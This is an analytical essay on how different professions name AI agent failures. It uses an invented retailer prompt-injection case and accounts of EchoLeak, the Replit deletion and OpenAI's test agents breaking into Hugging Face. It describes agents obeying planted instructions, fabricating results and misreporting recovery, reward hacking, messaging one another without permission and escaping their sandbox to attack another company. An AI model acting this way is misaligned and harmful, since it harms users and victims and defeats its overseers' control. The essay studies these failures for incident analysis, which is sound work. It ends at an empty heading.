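# How different professional vocabularies slow the recognition of recurring AI agent failures

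## What does it mean for one failure to have several names?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, accounts or other software. It can send an email or change a database, while a chatbot would only suggest how. When an agent does damage, the people who investigate often come from several professions, such as computer security, legal compliance, machine learning and product management, and each profession has its own words for what went wrong. Two records of the same kind of failure may therefore share no terms, so someone who finds one may never find the other.

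A furniture retailer gives an agent access to its customer database, and a manager tells it to tidy up: merge the duplicates, clear out the dead accounts. The agent works through an engineer's account, which can delete live records. Months earlier, a customer with a grudge had typed a line into the free-text notes on his own record, telling any automated assistant to delete every account in his region. The agent processes the line as part of its instructions and deletes 4,100 active customers. By noon four teams have each opened a ticket:

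- Product: "Cleanup agent deleted active customers' records"
- Compliance: "Automated erasure of current data subjects' personal data"
- Security: "Excessive rights on production database account"
- Machine learning: "Model followed instruction embedded in notes field"

All four titles are accurate.

### Why the failure lands on four desks

An ordinary clean-up script deletes what its author wrote it to delete, so a wrong deletion is a bug for the author to fix. An agent has more parts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and lets it act at its own discretion. This definition covers the work of two professions, since the people who train models are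 rarely the people who hand out database accounts.

The failure at the retailer required five things together: a model that follows stray instructions, an engineer's credentials, a tool that deletes, text from a stranger, and a manager's loosely worded authority. If any one of them had been missing, the customer records would probably still exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), an industry body's answer to NIST's request for information, makes a similar point about agents in general, that autonomy and tool use widen the reach of a security error and that managing an agent's identity and access rights is a separate difficulty. The Forum calls an agent's unintended or harmful behaviour a "rogue action", which could be a fifth title for the retailer's ticket.

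*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 failure modes and finds that what users can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on the deployment set-up as well as the model. With a read-only account, the same model would not have affected the retailer's customers.

A failure can also concern several professions when no attacker is involved. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) tested agents in simulated environments full of ordinary errors. Every tested pairing of model and surrounding software produced some "meltdown", such as leaking sensitive data, evading a rate limit or altering the system. Those actions breached security, privacy, safety and authorization boundaries, so a single harmless error could create work for several departments. The paper notes that earlier research had mostly treated reliability failures separately from safety and security failures.

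Security teams have a mature vocabulary, but it only partly fits agent failures. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among those who answered NIST that established cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

### Synonyms, and links in one chain

The product and compliance ticket titles are synonyms, so translating one into the other loses no meaning. Almost every term in one has a counterpart in the other ("deleted" and "erasure", "active customers" and "current data subjects", "records" and "personal data"), but a keyword search for either title would miss the other.

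The security and machine-learning tickets are a different matter. The security ticket describes a condition that existed before the agent started work, and the machine-learning ticket describes a step in the agent's behaviour on the day. Giving these two the same name would destroy information. The words that professionals use for the parts of such a chain have fairly settled meanings, at least when people use them carefully:

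| Term | Meaning | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A general type of flaw, of which many vulnerabilities are instances | Accounts with more rights than the job needs; software that mixes strangers' text with its user's instructions |
| Vulnerability | A specific flaw in a specific product that an attacker can use | This cleanup agent feeds the notes field to its model unmarked |
| Technique | A way of attacking, described from the attacker's side | Planting an instruction where an agent will read it |
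| Failure mode | A way in which a system goes wrong, with or without an attacker | The agent follows text that it should only have processed |
| Incident | An event in which an agent caused or contributed to harm | The deletion |
| Harm | The damage itself | Customers lose their order histories and warranties |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A week earlier, an engineer spots strange delete commands and cuts the agent off in time |

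"Prompt injection", the usual name for what the angry customer did, fits several rows because it covers both the attacker's action and the agent's response. The attacker places text in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows that text as an instruction.

The distinction matters because each link needs its own repair. Restricting the account's permissions would have saved the 4,100 records, but the model would have been just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions in another task, perhaps one where it can forward a mailbox. If the model had instead been taught to ignore the notes field, the account would still have had enough access for some other mistake to do damage. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, the vocabulary of a long-running classification of software flaws, defines two ways that flaws combine. In a "chain", one weakness creates the conditions for the next. For example,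 a program miscalculates how much memory it needs, because the number is too large for the space that holds it, and then writes past the end of the memory it reserved. In a "composite", which is close to what the retailer had, several weaknesses must be present at once, and removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, apply the same thinking to agents. They sort causes into system factors (how developers built the agent), contextual factors (what the agent encountered in use) and cognitive errors (flaws in how it observes, understands, decides or acts, without implying that it has a human-like mind). Their example is an agent that sends private data to a third party after a prompt injection. Poor input filtering is a system factor, and the web page containing the malicious text is a contextual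 one. Developers can improve the filter, and somebody else can block the page. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories can overlap, since a badly specified reward is part of the system and also encodes the task. An analyst could reasonably classify it as either or both. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, similarly distinguishes the source of a risk, the failure mode and the real-world harm. Under such a scheme, the retailer's four tickets are no longer rival explanations, because most of them describe different aspects of the failure.

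### Two faults in a vocabulary

Machine-learning researchers have at least three names for the failure in which an agent satisfies the literal wording of its goal but not its purpose, as when a coding agent told to make the tests pass rewrites the tests. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as the same thing. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) uses "cheating" for what agents do on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and classes it as an instance of specification gaming. It also cites findings from two testing organisations. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model "hacked" a chess environment in 88% of runs when outmatched, and METR found that frontier models "reward-hack" in 0.7% of runs on general tasks and in over 30% on research-engineering tasks.

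It is hard to say whether these terms are really synonyms, because papers define them differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) calls the older terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" closely related, but reserves "reward hacking" for exploits of the reward signal or of the evaluation itself. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for what it does once deployed, often as a result of that training. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) is inconsistent, first giving specification gaming as another name for reward hacking and then listing it as one of six kinds of reward hacking. Counting cases across these papers by name could therefore count some behaviours twice and miss others. The confusion also extends beyond research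 papers, since NIST lists specification gaming among the *security* risks of agents, alongside planted text and hidden backdoors.

The opposite problem is using one word for several things, and many terms for agent failures are used this way. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) calls such terms "suitcase words", a name borrowed from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and warns that papers that seem to be in dialogue may be referring to different concepts.

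"Safety" is one term with conflicting definitions. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) says that technical and policy people use its two title terms interchangeably or inconsistently, and proposes that safety cover unintentional failures and security cover deliberate attacks. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, instead treats security as a part of safety, with the added problem of malicious actors. The difference would matter at the retailer. Suppose a clerk had written the line in the notes as a reminder to a colleague. The agent would have done the same thing for the same reason, but under the 2025 paper's definitions the event would move from security to safety, and quite possibly to another team's records.

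Whether the retailer's near miss, in which an engineer cut the agent off in time, counts as an "incident" depends on the definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm for an incident and classes near misses as "hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes near misses if something outside the system prevented the harm, according to its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The engineer's intervention meets that condition, but a built-in safeguard working as designed usually does not. Security staff have no single definition. NIST's glossary entry *Computer Security Incident* collects definitions from a range of official documents. Some require actual or imminent jeopardy to a system, others accept potential jeopardy,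 and one includes any "anomalous or unexpected event".

Lawmakers have added narrower terms and attached deadlines to them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these terms. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened, while a "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53 can include a model deceiving its developer before anyone is hurt. These definitions can determine whether a company must report an event at all.

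"Red teaming" originally meant testing a system's defences by attacking it as an adversary would. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes how, for generative AI, the term increasingly also means provoking a model into hateful, biased or otherwise unwanted answers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a systematic review which found that the AI and cybersecurity red-teaming communities work mostly independently, with their own researchers and conferences. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on scope, structure or criteria. A retailer whose supplier promises a "red-teamed" agent therefore cannot tell whether anyone tried to hijack the agent's database account or only to provoke offensive answers.

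Technical labels can also mislead, by giving different failures the same name. According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), an agent stuck in an endless loop and an agent that slowly drifts across a safety limit may both be recorded as a "planning failure", although their causes lie in different parts of the design. This may be harder to notice than one failure with several names, because people who use different words have a chance of discovering the mismatch.

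MITRE tries to avoid the most overloaded words. In its glossary, it discourages using "sanitize" in the names of weaknesses, because the industry gives the word too many meanings, and suggests narrower words such as "filtering" and "encoding".

### Numbers, categories and conversion tables

Banning words works inside one organisation's list. Between professions, the usual remedies are identifiers, classifications and crosswalks, and they do different jobs.

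An identifier is a neutral number for one particular thing. A number plate identifies a vehicle without describing it, so two witnesses who describe a car differently can still use the plate to establish that they saw the same one. CVE numbers do this for individual software vulnerabilities, and the AI Incident Database does it for events. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attach a later article or lawsuit about the same event to the existing incident number. One number on all four of the retailer's tickets would have linked them by lunchtime, and each team could have kept its own terms.

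That number would not help another shop with the same trouble a month later. For this, people need a classification (also called a taxonomy), a set of categories that each hold many things, like the aisles of a supermarket. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains the difference for software: a CWE entry names a type of flaw, while a specific flaw in a specific product gets a CVE number. Choosing a category takes judgement. Coconut milk could sit with the tins or with the curry pastes, and two sensible managers may choose differently. Sidhu and colleagues think that several classifications of AI incidents can usefully coexist, since one may sort by cause and another by harm, but that conflicting definitions cause friction because legal duties depend on them. They leave open whether a failure that happens again is one incident or many.

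A crosswalk is a table that maps the terms of one scheme to those of another, as a shoe-size chart maps European sizes to British ones. Each scheme keeps its own labels, and some entries have no exact match. A crosswalk would be ideal for the retailer's synonyms, such as "erasure of personal data" and "deleted customer records". It would do harm if somebody used it to equate "excessive rights" with "followed embedded instruction", because those are different flaws that need different repairs.

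### Two claims about shared codes

A shared code is an identifier or category label that several organisations or professions agree to use. Its supporters claim that it speeds up repairs because a team that meets a failure can look up the code, find earlier cases and start from what others have learned. Perset and Aranda give a similar reason for writing definitions, arguing that people need the same terms to learn from failures across borders and prevent repeats. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) argues for acting early, because aligning reporting schemes after countries have built them would be costly. Both arguments concern learning and prevention, and showing that shared codes speed up repairs would require measuring how long repairs take.

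One objection to shared codes is that they fix categories before anyone understands the failures. Sidhu and colleagues note that a classification by technology from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other", and that constantly revising it would make comparisons over time unreliable. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* adds that categories based on symptoms can hide the cause that needs repair. If every shop filed its case under "accidental deletion", the planted instruction might go unnoticed for a long time. The objection is much stronger against classifications than against identifiers, because filing the retailer's deletion under "excessive rights" requires a view of why it happened, while numbering it does not.

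## How do four professions describe the same agent incident?

The furniture retailer and its four tickets are invented. Companies seldom publish their tickets, so readers can check only the names used in advisories, incident databases, press releases and papers. Three incidents have enough of these documents to compare: an email that could make Microsoft's office assistant leak data, a coding agent that deleted a customer's database, and a break-in at one AI company by agents that another company was testing. Where a profession has published no name for an incident, its usual terms suggest the name it would probably use, though this is weaker evidence than a document.

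### EchoLeak, June 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by pulling in relevant emails, files and chat messages. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could abuse this by sending the employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an ordinary question, its text could make Copilot send the attacker sensitive information from the employee's other material. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the finding became public on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft has confirmed that the flaw affected no customers.

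The discoverers used several names. In the lab's own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) calls the whole attack EchoLeak, a name that works much like an identifier. Ravia calls the central step an "LLM Scope Violation" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that Copilot runs on), meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model draw on trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia also compared the attack with a top-ten list of language-model risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, and found that three of the categories fitted in part. The best fit was indirect prompt injection, the kind that the retailer's angry customer used.

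If an existing category fitted, a new term needs some justification, and Ravia defends it by analogy with "stack overflow", a variety of "buffer overflow", the general name for writing past the end of reserved memory. Ravia argues that the narrower term was important in developing the "stack canary", a defence that makes most stack overflow attacks impossible. This is a serious argument for narrow names, although Aim Labs had also built a product against scope violations and so had a commercial reason to want the category recognised. The term "scope violation" also covers only part of the attack, because it leaves out how the data could escape, which was through gaps in Microsoft's handling of links and images.

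Microsoft described the flaw in different terms in its CVE record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. The record is titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability" and gives the cause as "Ai command injection". It does not contain "prompt injection", "scope violation" or "email", and "EchoLeak" appears only in the web address of a linked page. An analyst with the CVE number could get from the record to the discoverers' post in one click, but a search of the descriptions for the discoverers' terms would find nothing.

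The weakness code in the record is CWE-74, "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Output Used by a Downstream Component ('Injection')". It covers software that passes outside text to another component without neutralizing the parts that the component would treat as commands. Attacks on databases and web pages that long predate Copilot belong to the same family, so no one could use the code alone to find other AI assistants with the same problem.

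Even with a shared number and code for the flaw, Microsoft and NIST disagreed on how severe it was. On the usual ten-point severity scale, Microsoft scored it 9.3, or "critical", and NIST's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or "high". Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, but NIST's analysts disagreed on both points.

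Academic authors preferred the more familiar term, "prompt injection". *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study for an AI symposium, calls the incident a "zero-click prompt injection" and has "Real-World" in its title. *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of agent failures by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), objects to "Real-World" and records the event as demonstrated rather than realized, because nobody has documented harm to a customer. It also points out that Copilot retrieved the email only when a user asked it something, so "zero-click" means that the victim did not have to click on the attacker's content, not that the victim did nothing. Ezell and colleagues use the case twice, as an example of injected instructions and of an agent with excessive access to tools. They call Copilot an agent, but Ravia calls it a chatbot, so someone collecting "agent incidents" might reasonably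 leave the case out.

The description most useful for finding related cases came from a programmer's blog. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's post under the same title, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison calls the underlying condition the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and some way of sending data out. Ravia called EchoLeak a first in the headline, which can also be right, since the earlier attacks Willison describes needed the user to click a link and EchoLeak did not. But a product team that read only that EchoLeak was a "first" would have little reason to look up the earlier cases and their fixes.

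No compliance department has published a name for EchoLeak, so we have to infer one from the rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. EchoLeak would probably not qualify, because a flaw existed but no personal data is known to have reached an outsider. A compliance officer would therefore probably not record it in a register of breaches, and anyone searching the register for precedents would not find it.

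### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from requests in plain language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been trying it for more than a week when it deleted his live production database. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Hackread's *Replit AI Agent Deletes SaaStr Network Data Without Permission*. No attacker was involved. Lemkin had imposed a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed, and repeated the instruction several times.

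Besides deleting the database, the agent fabricated test results and data, and wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the old version was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known its recovery options. A machine-learning team would treat these as different faults, because an agent that invents answers needs different work from one that lacks documentation about its own platform. An incident description that says only "deleted a database" leaves out both possibilities.

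In posts quoted by The Stack, Lemkin wrote that Replit "goes rogue" and also that it was "a tool, with flaws like every tool". An investigator would look for intent after reading the first description and for defects after reading the second. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, was more specific. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. He described the incident as a product engineer would, placing the fault in the missing separation between the workspace for experiments and the live system. Replit started building that separation the same weekend.

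Masad's sentence does not mention the ignored freeze or the false statements. His fuller reply did address the freeze. Besides separating the databases, Replit improved its rollback system and promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. None of these changes would stop an agent from reporting invented test results, although a good rollback system makes a false claim about rollback less harmful.

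Two public databases recorded the event under different titles. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* has "Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze" in its title. To a security engineer, "unauthorized" usually describes an action that the system's access rules forbid. These commands worked, so the rules evidently allowed them, but the agent did not have Lemkin's permission. An engineer who took the title literally might look for a stolen password or a broken access check, when it would be more useful to ask why an instruction was the only safeguard.

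The OECD's AI incident monitor uses a plainer title, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which covers both the deletion and the fabrication. But the entry's reasons for labelling the event refer to "permanent data loss", even though Lemkin recovered the data. This mistake matters when comparing incidents by severity, because losing a database permanently is much worse than losing it for a weekend. The entry's summary is marked as AI-generated.

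Hackread, a security news site, called the deletion a "critical breach", though nobody had broken in. A compliance officer might agree, because the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental loss and destruction, and records about executives are likely to be personal data. If European law covered those records, the Replit deletion would be expected to count as a personal data breach and EchoLeak would not, roughly the reverse of what a layman would guess. This is only an expectation, since no published assessment calls the Replit deletion a personal data breach.

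A similar incident happened in March 2026. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, who runs a site for data professionals, lost a production database and its backups when Anthropic's Claude Code ran destructive commands during a server move. The monitor's explanation emphasises overreliance on the assistant and the lack of manual review and backup checks. "Accidentally deletes" and "unauthorized destructive commands" share no words, so a simple keyword search based on either title would probably miss the other.

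It is less clear that the two events are the same failure. Lemkin's agent acted against a direct order, but the account of Grigorev's case mentions no such order. The harms were closely similar, and a stronger barrier around live data would have helped in both cases, but a machine-learning team collecting examples of ignored instructions would be right to classify them separately.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

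In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw to exploit. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them began leaving messages for one another on a shared server, got onto the internet, and between July 11 and 13 compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

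METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Two METR staff members wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research.

Hugging Face had to name the event before it knew any of this. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an "intrusion", "unauthorized access" and an "adversary", and says the case matches the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting. The company reported it to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. These words would suggest to most readers that a criminal or a foreign government was behind the agent.

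On July 21 OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. This greatly changed the explanation of the incident but hardly affected Hugging Face's repairs. Hugging Face had already closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, which it would have had to do whoever was responsible. The security vocabulary was useful for these repairs but much less useful for preventing a repeat, because that had to be done in OpenAI's test environment, and nobody looking for an outside attacker would have started there.

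OpenAI's vocabulary shifted over the following five weeks. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the event a "security incident" during model evaluation and "an unprecedented cyber incident", and described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test. By August 26, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was also calling it misalignment, meaning that the models' actions departed from the goals of their assigned tasks. The company identified four patterns behind it: the agents cheated to raise their scores ("reward hacking"), kept going on tasks that looked impossible, exchanged messages without permission, and took on one another's goals.

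The technical report that OpenAI published the same day uses another term, "computer network exploitation", and has separate chapters of lessons for security and for alignment, although both describe the same weeks. A security engineer who read about network exploitation would learn how the agents got in but not that they were trying to pass a test. The term "reward hacking" conveys that aim but leaves out the victim. OpenAI illustrates it with an old boat-racing game in which the AI player circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. The comparison describes the cause fairly, but a list of reward hacks would then put a harmless video game next to a break-in at another company.

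Researchers also disagreed about what kind of cheating it was. OpenAI's July statement said that the models had tried to get the test's solutions. After examining about 1,300 transcripts, METR thought that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had the string of characters that the test asked for, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. "Stealing the answers" may therefore be wrong about the motive. OpenAI's August account is closer to METR's and adds that the extra effort did not improve the agents' scores.

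Two security organisations drew nearly opposite conclusions about how new the event was. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) presents it as the "first publicly documented autonomous AI attack". The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the escape a "classic containment failure" and also uses the phrase "emergent excessive agency". It stresses that there was no external adversary and describes the techniques, though not the autonomy, as mundane. "Containment failure" is probably the most practical of these names for a defender, since it connects the incident to decades of experience in isolating dangerous code, but it doesn't explain why agents with an unrelated task were attacking anything.

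Lawyers and officials added more names, usually with a legal purpose. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use "AI security incident" and "autonomous cyber incident", and doubt that the event meets state law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Mission Local reports that California's emergency office later said the event "did not meet the threshold", and quotes a policy advocate who spoke of "loss-of-control incidents".

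In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General calls the incident a "Massive Artificial Intelligence Data Breach" and an "AI lab leak", and investigates it under consumer-protection law. Lawyers and lawmakers are still debating whether computer-fraud law or consumer-protection rules fit such cases, according to Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026).

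"Data breach" would lead most people to expect stolen customer records. Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and was still checking whether customer data had been affected when it published. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* calls the event an "AI security breach" and mistakenly says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model. OpenAI says the main model was for internal use only and was never intended for release. The word "released" may reflect the vocabulary of consumer-protection law, which is largely about products that companies put on the market. Someone who relied on it would look for the failure in a product launch.

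Before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had encountered parts of the same problem in different forms. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, which is an automated search for open connections on a network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and the improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the shared server failed under the agents' activity. An investigation the next day found that someone or something had taken control of the server, and staff removed the credentials and blocked the routes involved. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or see what it meant. The tests resumed on July 7, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

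The warning signs had appeared as odd behaviour in training, a port sweep, an outage and a compromised server. The evidence does not establish that these different descriptions caused the missed connection. The responders in June had connected the sweep to the agents' messages, so at least some people knew about both, and the later failure may have been in judgement or in passing on information. OpenAI does not attribute the delay to vocabulary. It plans to centralise its incident response and is separately reviewing how it handles "alignment incidents" in training and testing, which suggests that the two kinds of report had been handled through different channels.

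### Searching for the three incidents

The names below are grouped by profession. Names in quotation marks are documented, and names in italics are what the profession would probably write.

| Profession | EchoLeak | Replit | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | "Ai command injection" (Microsoft, in the CVE record) | "Critical breach" (Hackread) | "Intrusion" (Hugging Face); "classic containment failure" (SANS Internet Storm Center) |
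| Machine learning | "Zero-click prompt injection" (Reddy and Gujral) | *Failure to follow instructions; fabricated output* | "Reward hacking" and misalignment (OpenAI) |
| Compliance and law | *Vulnerability without a personal data breach* | *Accidental loss of personal data, if European law applies* | "AI security incident" (Arnold and Llerena); "AI security breach" (Pennsylvania Attorney General) |
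| Product | *Fault in a hosted service, repaired by the vendor* | "Deleted data from the production database" (Masad, in LatestLY) | *No customer impact* |

Five of the twelve entries are expected rather than documented terms, so there is only partial evidence that the four professions use four different names for each event. The professions are also less uniform than the rows suggest. Security people variously called the Hugging Face event an intrusion, an attack and a containment failure, and OpenAI used the vocabulary of two professions in one report.

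In all three cases, people relied on a limit that the software enforced only in part. A politely worded email got past the filter meant to keep hostile instructions away from Microsoft's Copilot. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete data. OpenAI had cut its agents off from one another but left them a shared server. The closest thing to a common name is probably "excessive agency", which SANS uses for the Hugging Face event, or "excessive tool access", which Ezell and colleagues see in EchoLeak. Either term could be stretched to cover Replit. But the fixes had little in common, and a category broad enough to cover a mailbox assistant, a coding tool and a swarm of hacking agents would give an engineer only a general idea of where to look.

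Searching the accounts above for a single term gives patchy results. "Prompt injection" finds the discoverers' and academics' accounts of EchoLeak but misses Microsoft's CVE record of the same flaw, along with the other two incidents. "Injection" alone also finds the CVE record and Hugging Face's disclosure, but the disclosure uses the word for a conventional flaw in data-processing software, unrelated to manipulating a language model. "Breach" finds Replit, where it describes a deletion, and Hugging Face, where it describes a break-in, but misses EchoLeak. "Rogue" finds the same two incidents, mostly in the words of a frustrated customer and of politicians. "Misalignment" finds only Hugging Face.

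Cases related to each incident would be even harder to find. Searching for "scope violation" does not lead to Willison's dozen products, nor does "code freeze" lead to Grigorev's lost website. After OpenAI's disclosure, Mission Local reports, the public learned that systems from Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' live systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website earlier, in May. A researcher who had filed the Hugging Face event as a problem with one hacking test would have had no particular reason to connect it to these cases.

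All three sets of accounts do share one word, "unauthorized". In the CVE record it describes the attacker, in the AI Incident Database it describes the agent's commands, and in Hugging Face's disclosure it describes the access. Searching for the word would also return many unrelated security documents.

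## Why do the professions keep separate words?

The most obvious reason professions keep separate words is that the word for a failure usually determines what their members do next. A "vulnerability", for example, should be reported privately to the product's maker and fixed before the public hears of it, as happened with EchoLeak. Publishing the details earlier would show attackers how to exploit the flaw.

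"Serious incident" and "critical safety incident" are legal terms, and a compliance officer who applies one of them must notify a regulator by a deadline. A "model failure" goes to the people who train and test models, who typically turn it into a new test or training examples and need not tell outsiders. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that it needed better alignment, stronger protections during evaluations and closer monitoring of internal tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A "bug" goes into the product team's queue, where it competes with other requested changes. Replit moved faster after its agent deleted data, but that failure had been very public.

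These routines can conflict. A product team will want to repair a fault immediately, but the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, warns against reconfiguring the components involved, overwriting datasets or altering logs, because this may make later analysis unreliable. At the furniture retailer, an engineer who promptly fixed the cleanup agent could destroy evidence that the compliance team needed. A shared word would not remove this conflict, because the four teams would still have four procedures and would soon want separate words for them.

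### Three legal definitions

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that lawmakers left this definition unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

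Article 73 of the Act adds the duty to report, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance that Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, whose makers report to the Commission's AI Office. The retailer's cleanup agent probably falls under neither article. Deleting 4,100 customer records could still trigger the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches, so it is useful that the compliance team put "personal data" in its ticket title.

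California's law, SB 53, uses "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
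- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

Fortune (2026) summarizes the statute's definition of a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The statute also counts serious injuries towards the 50.

Even specialists' paraphrases can change these thresholds. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a critical safety incident as model behaviour that causes or "materially risks" death, serious injury or loss of control. Losing control of a model would be enough by itself under that wording, but the statute also requires that somebody be hurt. This difference mattered a great deal in July 2026.

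New York's RAISE Act was meant to be stricter. Governor Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) states that the final version, signed on March 27, 2026, adopts some of California's key definitions. The main remaining difference in reporting is speed. New York developers must report within 72 hours and need only a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, while California developers have to report only once an incident has definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

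| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| What starts the duty | An incident that has led to one of the four harms | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
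| Dates | Amendments in force since July 27, 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 |

AI CERTs, a training company, gives the same European deadlines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) includes California's 24-hour rule. Article 73 may have little effect for a while because the July amendments also postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, as the law firm COBALT reports. Under the same amendments, when one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office now supervises the system and receives the report, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

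### One breach, two answers

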